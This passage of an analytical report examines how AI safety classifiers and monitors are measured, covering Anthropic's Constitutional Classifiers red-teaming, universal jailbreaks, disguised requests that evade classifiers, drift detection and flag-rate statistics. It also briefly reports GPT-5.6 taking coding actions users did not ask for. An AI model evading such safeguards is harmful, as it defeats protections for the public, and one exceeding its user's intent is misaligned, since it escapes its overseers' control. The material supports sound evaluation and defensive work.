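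A company can also send test requests through the live product from ordinary-looking accounts. These *planted requests* test the whole system, including parts that an offline test of the classifier leaves out. Red-teaming of Anthropic's first weapons classifiers found a fault in one of those parts. One participant appeared to have defeated the classifiers completely, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) of an answer reach the user after the classifier had flagged it.

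Leong found another failure of this kind in reasoning models used as monitors, which work through a problem before they give a score. When Leong limited them to 16 tokens, three of these models spent them all on reasoning and returned no valid score in any of 100 attempts. Software that gives an empty answer a default passing score would then let everything through, but a few planted requests would reveal the problem at once.

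The company has to keep planted requests out of its published figures. In the running example, 300 planted requests in a million would quadruple the number of harmful requests and raise the flag rate by about a quarter.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two detailed tests of classifiers against known attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the earlier system. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a model with no safety training generate harmful and harmless conversations about them. They translated, paraphrased and disguised many of these conversations, then trained one classifier on users' messages and another on the model's answers. The second classifier scores each answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

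Including training data based on the list of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because it helped the classifiers separate harmless requests from harmful ones. A classifier that does this better can catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

The team was mainly worried about *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get around the safeguards on most questions in a subject. If a classifier blocks 90% of harmful requests at random, someone who needs answers to ten questions has a one in ten billion chance of getting them all at the first attempt. With a universal jailbreak, that person gets nearly all of them, whatever the classifier's average recall.

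To look for one, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for obtaining answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers that counted for all ten questions, though nine had them for more than six. No report had more than five answers as detailed as the unprotected model's.

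Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated this from usage logs and calibrated it with the participants' own reports. They say the calibration may make the estimate too high, so the paper's headline figure is a more cautious "over 3,000" hours.

But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much to deploy. The paper's much lower refusal rates are for later versions, which people did not attack directly.

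| Version | Subject | Test against attacks | Refusals on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four weapon types | 183 active red-teamers, about 4,720 hours | About 44% |
| Improved | All four weapon types | Sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teamers | About 1.74% |
| Improved | Chemical weapons only | Automated attacks | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

For the chemical-weapons version, the team generated thousands of disguised versions of ten questions, including 5,681 that used methods absent from training. With classifiers, the success rate of attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%, so the system stopped about 95%. Sampling error on 5,681 attempts would be about half a percentage point, but all the attempts were variations on the same ten questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. The team had also chosen the thresholds that caught the most attacks in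 its own dataset, within limits on false positives, which tends to make the system look more effective than it is.

Blocking an answer doesn't help if the harmful part has already appeared. In a set of about 10,000 answers, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts it did so too late. Counting those as misses lowers the figure to about 95.5%.

The choice of attacks to include matters more. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against a model with no safety training, about 16% succeeded. The others often failed because the red-teamers had changed the question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. With the prototype's safeguards, 0.5% of the prompts succeeded, which is about 3% of the number that worked on the unprotected model. The safeguards therefore stopped about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Counting every prompt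 would raise that figure to 99.5%, but most of those prompts failed even without the safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues also try to estimate how much their results would reduce real danger. In their model of a weapons project with 50 steps, someone with an unprotected model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step. With the prototype, the person gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, which lowers the chance to 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing the project falls by a factor of about 100,000. They present this only as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the steps being independent. A universal jailbreak would help at every step, and a person who fails at one can usually ask again.

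### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues first looked for weaknesses in the 2025 design and found that attackers could disguise a request or an answer so that neither looked harmful on its own. The successor therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The team then reduced the computation this required with the two-stage cascade, and finally added the probe.

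Disguising a request also makes the model less useful to the attacker. One method of disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Each miss lowers recall by the same amount, whether the attacker receives a good answer or a garbled one.

Red-teamers attacked four versions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

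| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0.050% |

The paper gives the rates without intervals. The intervals in the table come from the counts and assume that the discoveries are independent. Given these intervals, a single discovery in 198,000 queries is weak evidence that the production version is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the rebuilt 2025 design, there would still be about a 15% chance of at most one discovery in that many queries.

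The tests also differed in other ways. Before testing the last two versions, Anthropic changed the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants how it would grade their answers. It also counted only queries from people whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out those using the free access for something else. This cutoff could exclude a red-teamer who was unusually good at avoiding detection.

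None of these rates measures recall. The rate of 5 vulnerabilities per million queries measures how much searching it takes to find a serious weakness. It doesn't mean that the system stops 99.9995% of misuse, because a red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing one attack, many of them harmless experiments. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

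The outcome of such a search also depends on who is searching. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues reported no universal jailbreak for the first generation, but Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one from a bug bounty. It may have come from a public challenge in February 2025. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight levels of that challenge after participants had sent about 300,000 messages, although nobody had yet done so with a single method.

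### The refusal rate as a false-positive rate

Both papers measure robustness with red-teamers who are trying to break the system, and refusals with ordinary users. The red-teamers' success rate doesn't show how much of the misuse in ordinary traffic the classifiers catch, and the refusal rate doesn't show which refusals were wrong.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper gives it as a share of all production queries. The two rates are close only if harmful requests are much rarer than refusals. In the earlier calculation with 5 harmful requests in 10,000, about 90% of the refusals were right, so the false-positive rate would be about 0.005%. In practice, the refusal rate is an upper limit on the false-positive rate, so Anthropic's wording overstates how often its system refuses harmless queries.

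The comparison with the previous generation is more doubtful. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The older figure is a 0.38-point increase in refusals across 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 additional refusals, so chance alone could put the true increase anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The 0.05% comes from a month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper doesn't give the number of queries, but it is probably large enough to make chance unimportant. The two figures also differ in what they measure, because a conversation can contain many queries and the older figure covers only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and measured it on live traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%. The production version's rate is about a third lower than that, and slightly higher than the rates of the two versions in between.

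An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how the classifiers affect people who work on the subjects they guard. On chemistry-related chats from WildChat, the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% of requests, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself declined. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one academic test and 26% of those in GPQA, a harder test made up of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues think much of the problem is that the classifier can't interpret advanced chemistry well enough.

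### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI also uses a cascade for GPT-5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and only the conversations it flags go on to classification that takes more compute. As with Anthropic's cascade, overall recall can be no higher than the recall of either stage.

Many of the scores in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, measure how the model itself responds rather than the precision or recall of the monitoring around it. The jailbreak test and the disallowed-content tests for GPT-5.6 leave out the classifiers that surround the model in the product. A score of 0.995 on one of GPT-5's jailbreak tests means 99.5% of the model's replies were acceptable, not that a monitor caught 99.5% of the attacks.

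Live traffic can be used to check test-set scores if the behaviour is common enough to appear in a random sample. OpenAI did this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main chat model scored 64% lower for sycophancy than its predecessor. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the test set predicted the change fairly well. Misuse at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be too rare to check this way with a sample of ordinary size.

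In its one comparison of live safeguards, OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those on previous models. Recall could have risen tenfold only if the earlier safeguards caught at most 10% of misuse. More likely, many of the additional blocks stop requests that only might be harmful. OpenAI calls the new approach conservative and expects it to cause friction for legitimate users. Without a reviewed sample of the additional blocks, we can't tell how much of the increase is misuse.

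### Detecting a loss of accuracy without labels

Even a good estimate of recall goes out of date as people find new attacks or start using a model differently. The block rate is a poor warning of this, because a harmful request that gets through looks like any other permitted request. Researchers have therefore tried to detect such changes, called *drift*, without having people label new samples.

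One method, tested by Leong, compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from its normal traffic and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In simulations, it detected 86.8% of the changes and raised no alarms on matching traffic that hadn't changed. With a window of 100 scores, it raised the alarm after about 40 requests on average.

However, these changes were drastic, from harmless traffic to mostly harmful traffic. The test therefore shows that the monitor can detect a change in the mix of requests, but not that it can detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy. A real company's traffic also varies for innocent reasons, such as the start of a school term. When Leong used more varied traffic, the false-alarm rate rose by a factor of 5.4 unless the monitor had been recalibrated on similar traffic.

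Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to estimate a classifier's errors directly. They train small probes on its internal activity to predict when its decision conflicts with the company's written policy. One probe checks requests the classifier passed, where the only possible error is a miss, and another checks those it blocked. The average prediction for passed requests estimates the share that are harmful. The probes need labelled examples only for training.

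They tested this by gradually adding a new category of attack to the traffic of Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories. But by the median alarm, about 400 of the added requests had arrived, and attacks made up 11.5% of the traffic, more than a thousand times the share of harmful requests in the running example.

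The probes are also too imprecise to measure recall when misuse is rare. Their predicted probabilities were off by a little over 1 percentage point on average, while only 0.001% of unflagged requests in the standing example are harmful. Using the probes to correct the classifiers' decisions can also block more harmless items. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, this correction caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed, but the change in the share of harmless items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.

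After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu's method retrains the probes on newly labelled traffic and accepts them only if they perform about as well as before on a separate labelled sample. With a limited labelling budget, this succeeded in 79 of 100 cases. In the other 21, the next step was to retrain the classifier itself.

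## How much do the developer's own changes move the flag rate?

Suppose the developer in the running example improves its classifier so that it wrongly flags half as many harmless requests, while misuse stays the same. Flags would fall by 46%, from about 1,090 per million requests to about 590. If misuse halved instead and the classifier stayed the same, flags would fall by only 4%, to about 1,045.

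Even if all misuse stopped, flags would fall by only 8%, because that is the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A drop in misuse can't lower any classifier's flag rate by a larger percentage than its precision. If a company reports a larger fall, at least part of it must have another cause, and the developer's own changes are the first thing to check.

Flags can also fall because the developer raised the classifier's threshold, which cuts false alarms but lets more misuse through. If a higher threshold halved the false alarms but lowered recall from 90% to 60%, flags would fall by 49%, to 560. The published rate would be almost the same as with a better classifier that halved false alarms and kept recall at 90%, but 40 harmful requests per million would get through instead of 10.

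### Two changes to Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic made two large changes to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in the model's first two months. The first probably raised the flag rate, and the second lowered it.

Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026 with classifiers set to block almost all biology queries. It had concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and its classifier could not yet separate dangerous biology questions from ordinary ones very well. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

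The launch version was also strict on cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the safety margin of deliberately blocked, probably harmless requests was much larger than in any earlier launch. A later post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
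| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of the safety margin is in the third category. Anthropic can adjust the size of the margin, so it can raise or lower the flag rate without any change in what people ask. The effect could be large because low-risk requests are probably much more common than dangerous ones. If a million requests included 100 from the first two categories and 2,000 from the third, blocking 60% of the third category instead of 40% would add 400 flags, four times as many as catching every request in the first two would produce.

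Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It brought Fable back on 1 July.

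By then Anthropic had trained an improved cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

The 99% is the classifier's recall on a single technique, which probably makes up a tiny part of Fable's traffic. If 5 requests in a million used it, catching all of them would add 5 flags. If the new classifier also wrongly flagged one more harmless request in every 10,000, that would add another 100 flags. The flag rate in the running example would then rise by about 10%, and nearly all of the increase would be false alarms.

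The correct blocks may not have prevented much harm, either. Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in calling the bypass minor, since it was trying to get the export controls lifted. But if its account is right, the new classifier mostly blocked help that people could get elsewhere.

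The suspension makes it harder to compare Fable's flag rate before and after the change. The launch version had only three days of traffic, and many of those users were probably trying out a new model. After Fable returned, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. Those who did may well have asked for different things.

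On 7 August, Anthropic replaced its biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to spell out which benign uses are exempt, received comments on the changes from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or biology homework should now see far fewer fallbacks, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

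If everything the update let through was harmless, at most about 15% of the biology fallbacks at launch could have been for harmful or dual-use requests. That would be low precision even under Anthropic's rules, which count a flag on dual-use research as correct. The company had expected many false positives and accepted them so it could release early.

But the 85% fall doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more misuse than the old one. Suppose the launch version produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 20 of them for dangerous requests, and the new version produces 150. Those 150 could include all 20 dangerous requests or only 10, and the fall would be 85% either way. Anthropic published no miss rate for either version. It said it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, and it illustrated the smaller safety margin with a diagram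 that has no numbers.

Some of the fall may also come from the new rules rather than a more accurate classifier. An equally accurate classifier will flag fewer requests if its rules cover less. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to judge the old and new classifiers by the same rules.

### How the mix of requests changes the total

An 85% fall in biology fallbacks lowers the total number of fallbacks by much less if most of them concern other subjects. Here is an invented example with two products that start with the same fallback rate:

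| Per million requests | Chat app | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks before the update | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, for biology | 800 | 100 |
| Fallbacks after the update | 320 | 915 |
| Fall in the total | 68% | 8.5% |

The same update looks like a major improvement in the chat app but is barely noticeable in the coding tool. The company-wide figure depends on each product's share of traffic. If the shares are equal, total fallbacks fall by 38%, but if the coding tool has four fifths of the traffic, they fall by only 20%.

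The mix of traffic can also change after the update. If the coding tool's share of traffic grew from half to four fifths, the combined rate would rise by 29% even if the rate in each product stayed the same. Someone who saw only the combined rate might conclude that misuse was increasing or that the company had made its classifiers stricter.

An update can change the mix of requests. Biology students who gave up on Fable in June have a reason to try it again in August, and some of their questions will still trigger a fallback. Biology fallbacks in live traffic may therefore have fallen by less than 85%, even if Anthropic's test was accurate.

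### OpenAI's tenfold increase in blocks

While Anthropic was preparing to loosen its biology classifier, OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity safeguards. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 with safeguards that, by OpenAI's account, block roughly ten times more than earlier ones. Within a month, the two developers had changed how much they blocked in opposite directions, Anthropic by a factor of almost seven (an 85% cut) and OpenAI by a factor of about ten.

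Much of OpenAI's increase probably comes from the safeguards themselves. OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. It also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time. OpenAI plans to reduce the safeguards' effect on legitimate users as it learns from real use.

Blocks can also increase because the model behaves differently, even with the same users and the same classifier. In tests on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, sometimes by taking actions nobody asked for, though OpenAI says this was still rare. If a user asks the model to check one server and it starts probing others, a classifier that monitors the model may stop it, even though the user's request was ordinary.

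Users may also have changed what they ask. A model that is better at finding vulnerabilities is likely to attract more security professionals, whose work resembles an attack. People who are blocked often rephrase the question and try again, so a stricter classifier can produce several blocks for one task. OpenAI's option to retry a prompt on a less capable model might reduce these repeats by giving users another way to get an answer.

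OpenAI's "ten times" could include all of these effects, and OpenAI doesn't state a unit for it. Suppose the earlier safeguards blocked 100 requests per million, half of them harmful, and missed another 10 harmful ones. If the new safeguards blocked 1,000 requests from the same traffic, including all 60 harmful ones, precision would fall from 50% to 6%. Only 10 of the 900 additional blocked requests would be harmful.

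### Rerouted Codex users

Five months earlier, OpenAI had begun rerouting suspicious requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) that this might affect legitimate security work while the company was still calibrating its policies and classifiers.

Within days, users with no obvious connection to cyberattacks complained. One wrote in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found a response from 12 February that named GPT-5.2 as the model. The user reported being rerouted even after verifying their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

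Other users attributed the wave of reroutings to a bug, soon fixed, that had wrongly flagged some accounts for cyber abuse. The log is good evidence that the older model answered, but it doesn't show why. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the safeguard might occasionally flag legitimate or unrelated activity, but didn't describe the bug or say how many accounts it affected.

A short-lived bug can affect a monthly total as much as a large change in misuse. If a bug doubled the running example's false alarms for three days of a 30-day month, the month's flags would rise by about 9%. Misuse would have to more than double for the whole month to have the same effect. Daily figures would show the bug as a sudden jump and then an equally sudden drop, which is hard to mistake for a change in how people behave, but a monthly or half-yearly total would hide that pattern.

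OpenAI also planned a change that could lower the number of reroutings without making the classifier more accurate. At first, suspicious activity could cause a whole account to be rerouted, and the user got GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining the Trusted Access programme. The company said it would move to checking individual requests in most cases. If ten harmless accounts each sent 1,000 requests after a mistaken flag, account-level checks could reroute all 10,000. Checks on individual requests would reroute ten if each account had only one suspicious request.

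Outsiders can easily misread such changes because the record of a reroute isn't always next to the answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when people tested Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the software recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could credit Fable with Opus's work.

### What Meta could check and AI developers can't

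Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a larger change of this kind in January 2025. It loosened some of its rules on what people may post and changed its enforcement to make fewer mistakes. Particle News' *Meta's free expression shift slashes content takedowns as harmful posts increase* reports that Meta removed about 1.6 billion pieces of content in the first quarter of that year, down from nearly 2.4 billion in the previous quarter.

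On its own, that fall of a third could mean that Meta made fewer mistakes, that it left more harmful posts up, or that people posted fewer of them. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the US.

However, fewer mistakes can't plausibly account for the whole fall. Even if Meta had also halved its mistakes in the rest of the world, a fall of 0.8 billion would mean that it had made 1.6 billion wrong removals in the last quarter of 2024, two thirds of its total. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts the share of removals that were wrong at about one in ten by then, which is far below two thirds, even allowing for further improvements in between. So unless people suddenly posted much less prohibited content, Meta had also stopped removing a great deal of content that it would previously have taken down.

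Meta also estimates the prevalence of violating content, which could show whether users then saw more of it. Reviewers label a sample that includes posts Meta's enforcement systems never flagged. Prevalence hardly changed in most problem areas. The exceptions on Facebook were violent and graphic content, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to people sharing more violating content and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes.

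SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that even these small increases may hide a much larger one, because a system with relaxed enforcement detects fewer violations. That objection would apply to a count of removals, but the sample doesn't depend on what the enforcement system detects. A better reason for doubt is that Meta also changed its rules. A post that broke the old rules but not the new ones no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it. To measure how much users' exposure changed, Meta would have to label samples from before and after January under the same rules.

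The labels can change for other reasons too. In the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta said this was largely because changes to how it trained reviewers and organised their work had affected how they labelled the samples. Meta could therefore use prevalence to check its removal counts, but it also had to watch for changes in labelling.

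Meta's reports are also more open about faults than OpenAI's documentation was in February. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025. Readers can take the bug into account when they compare that quarter with others, though Meta's summary doesn't specify how long "very brief" was.

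### Running both classifiers on the same conversations

An AI developer can measure how a new classifier changes the flag rate by running it and the old one on the same stored conversations. The users, requests and model answers are then identical, so any difference in flags comes from the classifiers. Anthropic's 85% figure came from testing, probably of a similar kind.

To explain a change in the live rate, the developer also needs to separate the effects of a new model and of new traffic. Suppose that between June and August it replaces both the classifier and the model, and the live rate falls from 1,090 to 800 flags per million. It can change one thing at a time:

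| Classifier | Model | Requests | Flags per million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | June | 1,090 | |
| New | Old | June | 590 | −500 |
| New | New | June | 650 | +60 |
| New | New | August | 800 | +150 |

The first and last rows are live rates. For the second row, the developer runs the new classifier on the stored June conversations. For the third, it has the new model answer the June requests and runs the new classifier on the results. The new classifier lowered the rate by 500, the new model raised it by 60, and the change in traffic raised it by 150, for an overall fall of 290. A reader who saw only the two live rates would think that flagged activity had fallen by 27%, although the change in traffic had pushed the rate up.

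The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the August traffic has more biology questions, the old classifier would make more mistakes on it than it did in June. Suppose it would flag 1,400 requests per million with the new model answering. Measured on August traffic, the new classifier then removes 600 flags per million instead of 500. Both numbers are valid, so the developer can report both or take the average.

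OpenAI's deployment simulations already do something similar for the model, but they leave out the surrounding classifiers, so they don't explain the tenfold rise in cybersecurity blocks.

The comparison also makes it much easier to check whether a new classifier misses more misuse. Reviewers only have to search the requests that the old classifier flagged and the new one let through, rather than all the unflagged traffic. In the table, these are about 500 requests per million, assuming the new classifier flags nothing that the old one missed. If reviewers read 300 of them and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 500 were harmful. That is at most 5 requests, which would lower recall from 90% to no less than 85%.

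If the new classifier flags some requests that the old one missed, reviewers should read those too, because they may include misuse that offsets the losses. Neither group includes the requests that both classifiers missed, so the method shows which classifier catches more of the known misuse but not how much misuse there is in total. For the August biology update, that would still be much more useful than a percentage fall in fallbacks.

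Anthropic generally deletes Fable's traffic after 30 days, and the biology update came 59 days after launch, so the company would have needed to set aside a sample in June. It could also keep running the old classifier silently on a small share of new traffic, as it did when it tested Constitutional Classifiers++.

Stored conversations also reflect the old safeguards. When the launch version of Fable's classifier triggered a fallback, the log recorded Opus's answer and whatever the user asked next. The new classifier may need Fable's answer to the original question as input, in which case the developer has to generate one. No classifier test can recover how the conversation would have continued after that answer, since a user who received a good one might have stopped there instead of rephrasing the question three times.

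If the 150 extra flags in the last row of the table were all correct, misuse would have risen from 100 requests per million to about 267. But the flags could also come from biologists who returned once the safeguards became less strict, in which case misuse might not have changed. Reviewers can distinguish these cases by judging a random sample of flags from each month under the same rules.

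## Can deterrence be told apart from evasion?

Suppose the developer in the running example leaves its classifier unchanged but starts banning more accounts. Harmless traffic stays the same, and over the next few months flags fall from about 1,090 per million requests to 1,045. The bans may have deterred half the misuse. Or people may be sending as many harmful requests as before, but in forms that the classifier catches half as often. Or half the misuse may have moved to another company's model.

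| Per million requests | Harmful requests | Recall | Correct flags | All flags | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90% | 90 | 1,090 | 10 |
| Deterrence | 50 | 90% | 45 | 1,045 | 5 |
| Evasion | 100 | 45% | 45 | 1,045 | 55 |
| Displacement | 50 here, 50 elsewhere | 90% here | 45 | 1,045 | 5 here, up to 50 elsewhere |

The flag rate is the same in the last three rows because misuse affects it only through the base rate multiplied by recall, and halving either one halves the product. But deterrence reduces the misuse that gets through from 10 requests to 5, while evasion raises it to 55. Displacement looks like a success to the company that banned the accounts, but if the other service has no safeguards, the total across both services is also 55.

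Reviewing the flags by hand doesn't distinguish the three cases, since reviewers would find 45 harmful requests among 1,045 flags in each. More months of data don't help either, because each month adds one known number (confirmed harmful requests) and two unknown ones (misuse and recall), which statisticians call an identification problem. Suppose reviewers confirm 90, 75, 60 and 45 harmful requests per million in four successive months. Misuse may have fallen from 100 per million to 83, 67 and then 50 while recall stayed at 90%. The same counts would appear if misuse stayed at 100 per million and recall fell from 90% to 75%, 60% and then 45%.

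The timing of a fall in flag rates is also weak evidence of deterrence. A well-publicised wave of bans may lead people to stop misusing the system or to hide their misuse, and either response could cause a sudden drop in flags.

### What each explanation predicts

To choose between the explanations, the developer needs a second measurement that they would affect differently.

| Measurement | Deterrence | Evasion | Displacement |
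|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on planted requests that use current disguises | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| Harmful requests found when a better detector re-scores stored traffic | Fall | Unchanged | Fall |
| New accounts linked to banned users | Few | Many | Few |
| Misuse on other services | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |
| Signs of harm in the outside world | Fall | Unchanged or rise | Roughly unchanged |

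The most direct way for a company to check recall is to plant harmful requests and count how many the classifier flags. 45 correct flags imply 50 harmful requests if the classifier still catches 90% of the planted ones, and 100 if it catches 45%. But a company that replays last year's attacks may measure 90% even if the classifier catches only 45% of current ones, and wrongly conclude that its bans worked.

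If the company has kept the traffic, it can also re-score it with a later detector. Suppose that detector catches 80% of harmful requests, disguised or not. It would find 40 per million if bans had deterred people, and 80 per million if people had learned to evade the original classifier.

Links between old and new accounts show only the minimum number of people who return, because someone who hides the link well looks the same as someone who gave up. Misuse on other services is the clearest sign of displacement, but a company can't see it without help from competitors. Harm in the outside world matters most but is the hardest evidence to use, because fraud has many causes besides AI and attacks with biological weapons are too rare to show a trend.

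### The fall in CyberTipline reports

One large fall in a count of detected abuse has had this kind of scrutiny. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, to which US online platforms must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. Souras (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer, explained the fall on its behalf to a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*.

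More than half of the 15.7 million drop in reports came from a change in counting. In March 2024 Meta began to "bundle" reports, so that thousands of people sharing the same viral image could produce a single report. When NCMEC unbundled the figures, it counted 29.2 million incidents in 2024. Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million of the drop, which leaves 7 million that it doesn't explain.

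Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents, even after adjustment for bundling. Between December 2023 and the summer of 2024, Meta made end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger, which prevents the company from scanning messages. Souras calls this the most probable cause of the remaining fall. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss also each sent at least 20% fewer reports, without explanation. Since Facebook's fall nearly equals the total fall, increases at other companies must have roughly offset the decreases at these five.

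Souras told the subcommittee that the decrease "does not mean fewer crimes are occurring". Her figures can't prove that, because encryption hides whether offenders continued or stopped. But lower recall is a much easier explanation than deterrence for a fall concentrated at one company in the year it became unable to read many messages. Offenders didn't have to change their behaviour to evade detection. Comparing Messenger with the unencrypted parts of Facebook would be a stronger test, since encryption would reduce detection only in Messenger.

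The next year's increase was just as misleading. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports, up 0.8 million, but more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had scanned data used to train AI models. Without those, the total would have fallen slightly. In *Data Insights*, NCMEC warns that its figures represent "only a level of reporting" and don't measure how common the crimes are.

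### Experiments with warnings

Researchers can rule out many of these explanations by running an experiment in which only some people, chosen at random, see a warning. Both groups face the same classifier in the same weeks, so any large difference between them comes from the warning. But if the researchers use that classifier to count violations, the difference may still reflect evasion rather than deterrence.

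One way around this is to measure behaviour without a classifier. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* describes a trial on a fake website that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly sent 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter either straight to the landing page or first to a warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, 60% of the men who saw no warning clicked "enter", compared with 43% of those who saw a text warning.

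Disguised wording can't explain that difference, because the researchers recorded only whether each man clicked. The warning stopped more than a quarter of those who would otherwise have entered the site. But they may have visited a similar site afterwards, so the trial can't separate deterrence from displacement.

#### Prompts on Twitter

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a milder intervention on Twitter (now X). When a user was about to post a reply that a classifier scored as offensive, Twitter showed a prompt offering a chance to review it first. The user could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. The six-week experiment included 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt.

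Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20. They didn't send fewer replies overall, which suggests that the prompt didn't drive them off Twitter. They were also 12.9% less likely to write five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. (The paper's discussion puts this at 20%, but the counts in its own table give 12.9%.)

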